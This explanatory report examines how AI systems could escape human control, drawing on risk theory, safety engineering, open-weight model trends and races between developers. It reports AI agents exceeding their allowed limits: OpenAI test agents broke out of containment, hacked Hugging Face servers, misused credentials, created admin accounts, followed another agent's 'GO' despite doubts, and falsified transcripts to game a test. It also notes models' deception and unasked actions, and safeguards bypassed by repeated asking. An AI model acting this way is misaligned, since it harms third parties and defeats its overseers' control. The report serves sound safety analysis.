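The same arithmetic applies to people who all want the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents who can each take some step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each agent makes an estimate with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance that one agent wrongly goes ahead is

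$$p = 1-F(-V)$$

and the chance that at least one of them does is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of misjudging the step badly enough to take it. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. No agent is biased, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, believing they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas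 of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse applies much better to idealists and careless experimenters than to people who want mass death. It can also cause harm in a much smaller group. Perhaps one person in a million would try to end the world, but a sensible person can easily misjudge whether releasing a model is safe, so a dozen people able to publish one may be too many.

Sensible people might allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses a result from voting theory to show that acting on one's own impression is not an equilibrium among altruists who understand their situation. An agent's decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, and their holding back is evidence that the step is bad. A rational agent should therefore require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a simple case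 in which good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice, since they would need to know roughly how many others could act and how wrong everyone's estimates tend to be. Their proposed "principle of conformity" is easier to follow. It asks people in this position to hold back as much as is needed to lift the unilateralist's curse, for example by accepting a majority vote among those able to act, even if they still disagree. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for the principle, because most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember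 the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. The first reply seems stronger for AI than for leaks, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about people who intend destruction. It opens with a thought experiment in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Many cities would probably not have survived. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks it was luck that physics made nuclear bombs so hard to build, and asks what will happen if some future invention is as easy to use as the imagined bomb.

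Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

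In the formula, *Np* measures the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people who have the means to act. Bostrom mostly discusses policing and global governance, which would make it harder to act or to succeed. In a reply, Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual itself by deradicalising people.

Bostrom also points out that the danger depends on how much harm a single success does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year of work, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could release a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The formula for the chance of at least one success fits only the pathogen case. If devastation took ten successes in the same year, and the average were one a year, the chance of devastation that year would be about 1 in 9 million, compared with 63%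 if one success were enough.

An AI agent that copies itself faster than anyone can remove it resembles the pathogen, because it only has to escape once. An agent that administrators can confine to a few networks is more like the small bomb. The hypothesis also covers deliberate misuse, as does Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI.

### Training a model, running one and changing one

Very few organisations can train a frontier model from scratch. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. But training a model of any given size gets easier over time. The computing capacity the industry adds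 each quarter is doubling every nine months, so an amount that only the largest companies could afford a few years ago is now much easier to rent.

Running a finished model takes vastly less computing than training it. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter that it uses, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about four more operations per parameter, to work out how to adjust it, and it goes through trillions of tokens. Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens:

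| Task | Tokens | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about $13 million |
| Retrain it on new examples | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | about $7 |
| Run it to write several novels' worth of text | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 20 cents |

The costs assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. These costs are all too low, because a frontier developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and someone who retrains a model has to prepare the examples and needs many chips at once to hold the model. But the ratios between the costs are about right, and on these figures retraining is two million times cheaper than the original training.

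This is why open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, matter so much for *N*. A person who downloads one avoids the cost of training it. The strongest of them in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it has 3 trillion parameters and that Moonshot made it by further training an existing model, Kimi K3. Outsiders can further train their own copies on a smaller scale, possibly to remove the safeguards.

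Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 1.5 terabytes of memory, so it needs rented servers rather than a home computer. But any given level of ability may not require servers for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

People can pay Moonshot to run the model instead of running it themselves. This costs $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can stop these customers more easily, because it can watch what they do and close their accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options for copies that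 other people hold. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long a few companies control access to an ability before nobody does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a combined index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4.

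Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that some open models were trained on the public questions, or very similar ones, which would inflate their scores on those tests.

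Cybersecurity skills bear more directly on an AI's ability to escape and spread. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed the best closed models in this area by six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

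AISI estimated the gap from its own tests at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI later found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap had broadly held. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

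No released model has yet shown that it can escape human control for good, so *N* may still be zero for the act that Bengio fears. If a closed model gained that ability and the recent lag between closed and open models held, an open model would have it within a year at most, and *N* would grow from the staff of a few companies to everyone who can rent a server. The real delay could be somewhat longer because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach a given level privately before they release anything.

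### Would defenders with better AI stop it?

A common objection to Bengio's argument is that it assumes the people facing a rogue AI have no comparable AI of their own. By the time a lone actor can get hold of a dangerous system, governments and large companies will have had better ones for months and will have far more chips to run them on. A system that could have overwhelmed the world of 2023 might achieve little once more capable systems are widespread, in which case *q* would be tiny however large *N* became.

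Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders such a head start. In April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and offered it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. The head start lasted less than five months. GLM-5.3 has comparable abilities, and in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its comparison calls for some caution, but Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to build attacks and met no refusals.

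Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they have the repaired software, and defenders may be too slow to deliver it. Epoch AI studied this delay using the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of its security fixes before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 the information that was public at each release and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

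The attacks are cheap only after someone has done the initial research. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on that research, which would put the first attack beyond most amateurs. Anyone who obtained the finished set-up could repeat the attack for much less, so *N* might stay small until one capable person shares their work.

The experiment also has encouraging results for defenders. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, previously unknown vulnerability as well as the published one. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release. The researchers spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and failed, although a better model or better instructions might have succeeded. Both browsers now ship updates every week, and developers could also keep fixes private until they are ready to release them.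 The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

Attack may also be easier than defence for reasons that better AI does not remove. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect every hospital and power company, including those that still run old software. The difference could be greater in biology, because releasing a pathogen takes moments and vaccinating a population takes months. However, an escaped AI would have to stay hidden and keep finding computers to run on for as long as people were looking for it, so defenders who missed it at first could still catch it weeks later. The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders, so the tests could not measure how well an AI would evade pursuit. The newer networks have stronger security, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched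 could complete the hardest one.

Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks, according to AI companies' security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep these abilities from malicious actors. This is good evidence that *N* is large for AI-assisted hacking. It is much weaker evidence about *q* for loss of control, because hackers who steal data or money generally keep control of their tools, and an AI that had to survive without its owner would need several other abilities.

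The last reply to the objection is that defenders might not be able to trust their own AIs. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, the defenders' systems have the same fault as the attacker's. Defenders could give their AIs broad powers over important networks and risk losing control of them too, or restrict them so tightly that they respond slowly, whereas a reckless attacker would accept no such limits. Defenders can avoid part of this dilemma by giving their AIs work that people can check, such as finding software bugs, which an engineer can test. Checking is harder when an AI has to decide within seconds whether to cut a hospital off from the internet. But if the strongest systems are this untrustworthy, they could escape control without a lone actor's help, and how a few frontier developers manage them may matter more than the size of *N*.

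## Failures inside a single developer

A frontier developer can lose control of an AI system even if every employee wants it contained and none is reckless. The system may get out because a warning went to the wrong team, or because each team relied on a safeguard that another had switched off. Sociologists and engineers have studied such failures in power stations and spacecraft for decades, and researchers who worry about AI companies have borrowed many of their ideas.

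### Accidents that nobody wants

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, in that their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

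In March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Each fault was unremarkable on its own, but for more than two hours nobody understood how the faults were connected.

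A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected "normal" accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he doubted that more safety devices would help much, because each device adds a part that can interact with the others. He also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow a central plan immediately, and an organisation can hardly do both.

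The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can drift towards an accident over several years. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. From 1981 on, engineers found damaged rings after some flights. They analysed the damage and concluded that enough safety margin remained, so the flights continued. Over time, they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to meet a schedule, but they had largely followed the rules. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers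 challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

Most hazardous industries use several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The psychologist James Reason compared them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. An accident happens only if the holes line up. If four safeguards each miss 10% of dangers and fail independently, 1 danger in 10,000 gets past all four. But the same cause can weaken all of them. Suppose everyone is so hurried in the week before a launch that each safeguard misses half of the dangers, and 1% of dangers arise in such weeks. Overall, about 1 danger in 1,400 then gets past all four safeguards, and most of those arise in the weeks before launches.

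Hendrycks and colleagues apply this work to AI developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They argue that engineers understand nuclear reactors fairly well, but nobody fully understands how large neural networks work. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers were training an early language model to write more agreeable text when someone tidying the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model spent a night learning to write hateful and sexually explicit text before anyone stopped it. Their remedies are mostly familiar from other industries: several layers of defence, loose coupling, staged releases, internal audits, and a culture in which staff question what they are told.

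Perrow's theory fits an AI company less well than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because staff can usually pause a training run or a test, which nobody can do with a melting core. This helps less if staff don't know something is wrong.

### Control as a loop

Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that examines how the parts of an organisation control one another, as well as which parts might break. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed its accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens because nobody kept a system within its safe limits. In the matching procedure for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each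 could come about.

The simplest control structure is a loop:

**controller → action → controlled process → feedback → controller**

In a heated house, the thermostat is the controller, switching on the boiler is the action, and the temperature reading is the feedback. The controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat's picture is a single number. Managers at an AI company have a much vaguer picture of what their AI model can do, and it may be months out of date. Barrett and colleagues look for possible failures in each part of the loop. For a company that is deciding whether to launch a model or keep it running, they could include these:

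| Part of the loop | In an AI company | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's rules | Conditions for launching or stopping a model | Nobody has decided which test result would block a launch |
| Process model | Managers' beliefs about the model | The beliefs come from tests of an earlier version |
| Action | An order to pause a run or withdraw access | One team obeys, but another has a copy that keeps running |
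| Controlled process | The model and the systems it can reach | An engineer connects the model to a new tool |
| Feedback | Tests, automatic monitoring and staff reports | The monitoring leaves out some uses, or results arrive too late |

Real companies have many such loops, often one above another. A board controls the executives who control a research team, so the board's understanding of an AI model depends on what the executives choose to pass on. Barrett and colleagues stress that a hazard can arise even if every AI system works exactly as its developers trained it to.

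In an invented example, a company's launch committee meets on a Friday. The safety team received the final version of the model on Monday. The team's short tests take two days, and the model passes them. Another test, in which the model works alone on long tasks, takes nine days. The committee sees only passing results and approves the launch. The following Wednesday, when thousands of customers are already using the model, the long test shows that it starts to delete records of its own mistakes after several hours of work.

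Nobody in this story hid anything or broke a rule, and the test worked. In STPA, an action can be unsafe because it comes at the wrong time, and here the approval came five days before the feedback it depended on. The committee's process model was also wrong, because its members took the lack of reported problems as a good sign. Starting the long test earlier would help, as would a rule that nobody may approve a launch until the test has finished. Hiring more testers might not, because their findings could also arrive late.

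The late warning is also harder to act on. On Friday, the safety team would only have had to persuade the committee to wait, but on Wednesday it has to persuade the company to withdraw a product from its customers. Managers will probably want stronger evidence for that. The night before the Challenger launch, the booster engineers similarly had to show that flying was unsafe, when all they could show was that nobody knew whether it was safe.

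Barrett and colleagues work out their framework only for a simple loop with an AI system already in operation. They leave cases with many AI agents, self-improving AI systems or no single controller for later. The method also doesn't address alignment or whether anyone should build a given system. It is most useful for finding where a company would fail to notice or stop a misaligned system.

### Models that run inside the company first

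Developers run every AI model internally before anyone else can use it, because staff have to test it. They also have reasons to keep their strongest models in internal deployment for longer. A new model can write code and run experiments for its successor, and some models are research prototypes that the company never plans to sell. A developer may also delay a release because the model is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

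Some dangers are greater inside a company than outside it. Staff can connect a model to research computers and unpublished code that no customer could reach, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it misbehaves. Safeguards inside the company can also be weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several safeguards that the company provides with its public products, including standing instructions for the model, filters for dangerous requests, and "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they take effect.

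When OpenAI tests how well a model can hack, it switches off some of these safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to try. Very capable models therefore run with few safeguards, and the test environment has to contain them almost by itself. OpenAI later found that the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure during a hacking test.

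At a briefing in Washington on September 29, 2026, two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, complained about missing internal safeguards at AI companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported their remarks on October 2. One, Alan Chan, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this may have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one. He also warned that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they actually use their models. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Two competing developers thus had a similar gap, so it was probably not just one company's oversight.

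### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but the containment failed. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

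The agents were trying to get a good score on the test. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI later examined the messages that agents had exchanged and found that 93% of the tasks discussed in them were among those 198.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part, and others continued after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused for this reason, then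 continued when another agent posted "GO", treating that as permission.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got them. The scorer OpenAI used did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

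Some of this behaviour came from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The feedback in the control loop was wrong, because training rewarded cheating as success and so encouraged more of it.

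### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The company's own account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
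| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal service | They closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
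| July 19–20 | A new security alert led back to ExploitGym | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the breach the next day |

No one person at OpenAI seems to have had both the full picture and the duty to act on it. The team that saw the messages in May was not in charge of the response in July. The on-call staff in June knew about the messages and decided that the test could go on. The leaders in July had the authority to keep the tests closed but did not understand what the agents had been doing. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is so spread out among contributors that it is hard to hold anyone to account. Outsiders can still reasonably hold OpenAI responsible as a company.

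Staff treated the incident as an ordinary security breach. On July 5 they closed the route the agents had used and told the supplier about the weakness, and they resumed work two days later. This would be a reasonable response to a single faulty component, but the agents still had impossible tasks and the same habits from training, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The managers had fixed the fault but not their process model, in which the agents were test subjects rather than something that would look for another way out.

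This case partly resembles the normalisation of deviance, since staff saw several odd events over two months and let work continue each time. The advice on June 27 is the closest parallel. However, the engineers in Vaughan's study had examined the damaged rings and decided the risk was acceptable, while OpenAI's account suggests its leaders did not know what the risk was. Perrow's idea of complexity fits well, because more than a thousand agents combined in a way nobody had planned. Tight coupling fits only the end. The company had weeks to act on the early signs, but on July 19 the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in the few hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop them.

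OpenAI had chosen to run the test without its usual safeguards, and this one decision removed what might have looked like four separate layers of protection on paper. The public filters, the standing instructions and auto-review were all missing. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning covered most of its internal use of coding agents, but it did not run on these tests either.

Nearly all the evidence about the company's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. The three outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response and planned reforms. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how it drafted the report,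 but it stands by its findings. OpenAI says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but it has not explained in detail why they did not. It was still reviewing its procedures when it published its account in August.

### Stopping the agents and repairing the damage

OpenAI learned about a week after the attack that its models were behind it, Fortune (2026) reported. The discovery might have taken longer without some luck, because the alert on July 19 concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack.

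About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. During the first hours of July 20, responders shut down programs agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another version still running. This is the failure of action in the table above, in which a stop order does not reach every copy.

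Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its access keys. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. However, one agent had copied some private data into a public dataset, where other people could have seen it. The same source reports that two members of the US Congress cited the breach when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" on July 23.

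OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests where they use tools. It is also drawing up rules on which events staff must report, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

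OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which nobody did in June.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". This is right under Uuk and colleagues' definition, by which a developer loses control when it can no longer reliably predict or steer what its system does. The incident also fits much of the EU's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models, although it could shut them down once it knew what they were doing.

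The incident was a temporary loss of control that no human intended, and it took the active form because the agents worked around the limits on them. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The agents depended on an evaluation that OpenAI could end. Stopping them took days, and the repairs and delays were expensive, but OpenAI and Hugging Face continued to operate.

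*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* offers a practical test of whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse and halt what an AI system does. The result on this test is more mixed. OpenAI failed to constrain the agents. It could halt them only after noticing them, and it missed one version for more than a week. It could undo much of the damage. Auditing was hard because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

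This incident fell short of a lasting loss of control partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. They had nearly two weeks of unauthorised internet access before anyone stopped them. More capable agents with a reason to keep running could have used that time to establish themselves on computers that OpenAI could not switch off. This is probably why one of the outside investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last.

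### GPT-6.1 Astra and organisations that rarely fail

Two months later, OpenAI's internal checks did stop a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one about staying within its authority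 and one about reporting what it had done.

The control loop worked in this case: the tests looked for the right behaviour, the results arrived before the launch, and managers acted on them even though the product was nearly ready. This was missing in the Friday committee example. But withholding a model from release protects only the public, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. For internal deployment, the more relevant check is an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, which OpenAI describes in its safety overview of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. There is little evidence so far about how well the internal rules work. Gioino reports that in the week before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

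The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports a more hopeful school of thought than Perrow's. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote that staff in these organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Weick and his co-authors retell the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an aircraft engine could have sucked it in. His superiors sent all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day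 they commended him at a formal ceremony.

These habits come close to resolving Perrow's dilemma about authority, because a carrier runs by strict central procedures but lets a junior sailor interrupt them. An AI company could do much the same. If the team that noticed the messages in May had been able to stop the tests, and had expected praise for it, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in this direction.

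The comparison is limited because a carrier's crew practises the same landings thousands of times, with aircraft whose behaviour engineers know well, whereas a frontier developer replaces its main product every few months, and each new model may do things the last one could not. High reliability also depends on spare time and staff, which are hard to protect when rivals are moving fast. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls, some involving the safety devices themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. He had expected the high-reliability view to do better, since the weapons had a good safety record and the military took enormous care with them.

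Good habits can also fade. NASA reformed its safety procedures after the Challenger disaster, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators, whom Vaughan helped with their report, found that the same kind of drift had returned within 17 years. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its new rules were only weeks old and memories of the Hugging Face attack were still fresh.

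## Competition between developers and states

Testing and oversight take time and staff, and a developer with close rivals may feel that it can spare neither. States can feel this pressure too, and it is the first step by which competition could lead to loss of control. Every company in an industry might want the whole industry to test new models for an extra six months, but still refuse to do it alone.

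### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe this trap with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.

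Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 to whoever gets there first. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning. A developer that rushes always beats a careful one, but its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both rush, each again has an even chance, and the winner's system is just as dangerous. These invented numbers give a developer the following expected payoffs:

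| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Rush** | 70 | 35 |

Rushing gives a developer a higher expected value in both columns, so both developers rush. Each can then expect 35, rather than the 50 they would each get if neither rushed, and everyone else faces a 30% risk of disaster.

If the risk is higher, and a rushed system causes disaster 60% of the time, a developer that rushes against a careful rival gets only 40, so two careful developers who trust each other have no reason to start rushing. But a developer that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing, because it gets 20 instead of nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, since each side only needs good evidence that the other is being careful.

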